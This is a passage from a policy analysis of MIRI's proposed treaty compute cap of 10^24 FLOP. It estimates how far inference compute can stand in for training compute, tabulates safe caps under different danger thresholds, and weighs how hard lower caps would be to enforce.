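How low the cap would need to be depends on how much training compute it takes to make a model dangerous with ordinary inference, which nobody knows. MIRI chose 10^24 FLOP because of this uncertainty, the strength of current models, and the algorithmic progress it expected before the treaty took effect. It didn't include a separate margin for inference.

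The exchange rates give a rough idea of that margin. Most measured and estimated rates are between 0.7 and 2 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training, so replacing a tenfold increase in training compute takes 5 to 100 times as much inference. Even a small group could pay for that on a few tasks. The margin therefore has to cover all the training that inference can replace before the gains stop.

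The table divides each possible danger level by Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates of that amount (one, two, and three to four orders of magnitude). It then divides the result by nine to account for two years of better algorithms at MIRI's rate of threefold a year.

| Training FLOP at which a model becomes dangerous | Safe cap for most tasks | Safe cap for sequential reasoning | Safe cap where answers are easy to check |
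|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 10^23 | 10^22 | 10^20 to 10^21 |
| 10^26 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^21 to 10^22 |
| 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^22 to 10^23 |

If danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, the cap in the draft has about the right margin for most tasks but is ten times too high for sequential reasoning. If inference compute can replace training compute as much in cyberattacks as in programming and formal mathematics, the cap would be at least 100 times too high for work such as finding software flaws.

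These margins are very uncertain. They could be too large because the estimates start from models that answered immediately, whereas the near-frontier models MIRI used for comparison, such as DeepSeek-R1, already reason at length. Judgements about the danger of those models therefore include some of the gain from inference. The margins could also be too small if repeated sampling or a new technique keeps working beyond the measured range. The margin for easily checked answers is the least certain.

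A lower cap is also harder to enforce. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, 10^22 in a week and 10^21 in less than a day. To keep the two-year delay under a cap of 10^22 FLOP, governments would have to monitor anyone with more than about a sixth of an H100's computing capacity. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the rule would cover many home computers. A cap of 10^23 FLOP, which allows ten times more room for inference than the current draft, may be close to the lowest cap that inspectors could enforce.

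Even a well-chosen margin would apply only to new models. If a company could keep running an older model trained with 10^26 FLOP, extra inference might make it perform like one trained with 10^27. Lowering the cap on new models from 10^24 to 10^23 would stop other developers from catching up, but it wouldn't make the strongest existing model weaker.

A narrower treaty could help by limiting how much inference the few companies running the strongest private models give any one customer or research team, while leaving smaller models alone. These companies already identify customers and count tokens, and they run the models mostly at large sites that inspectors would already be monitoring. The limit would still require the companies' cooperation, and it couldn't cover models that anyone can download. Each strong model that a developer releases for download before the treaty takes effect therefore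 gives unrestricted inference a more capable starting point.
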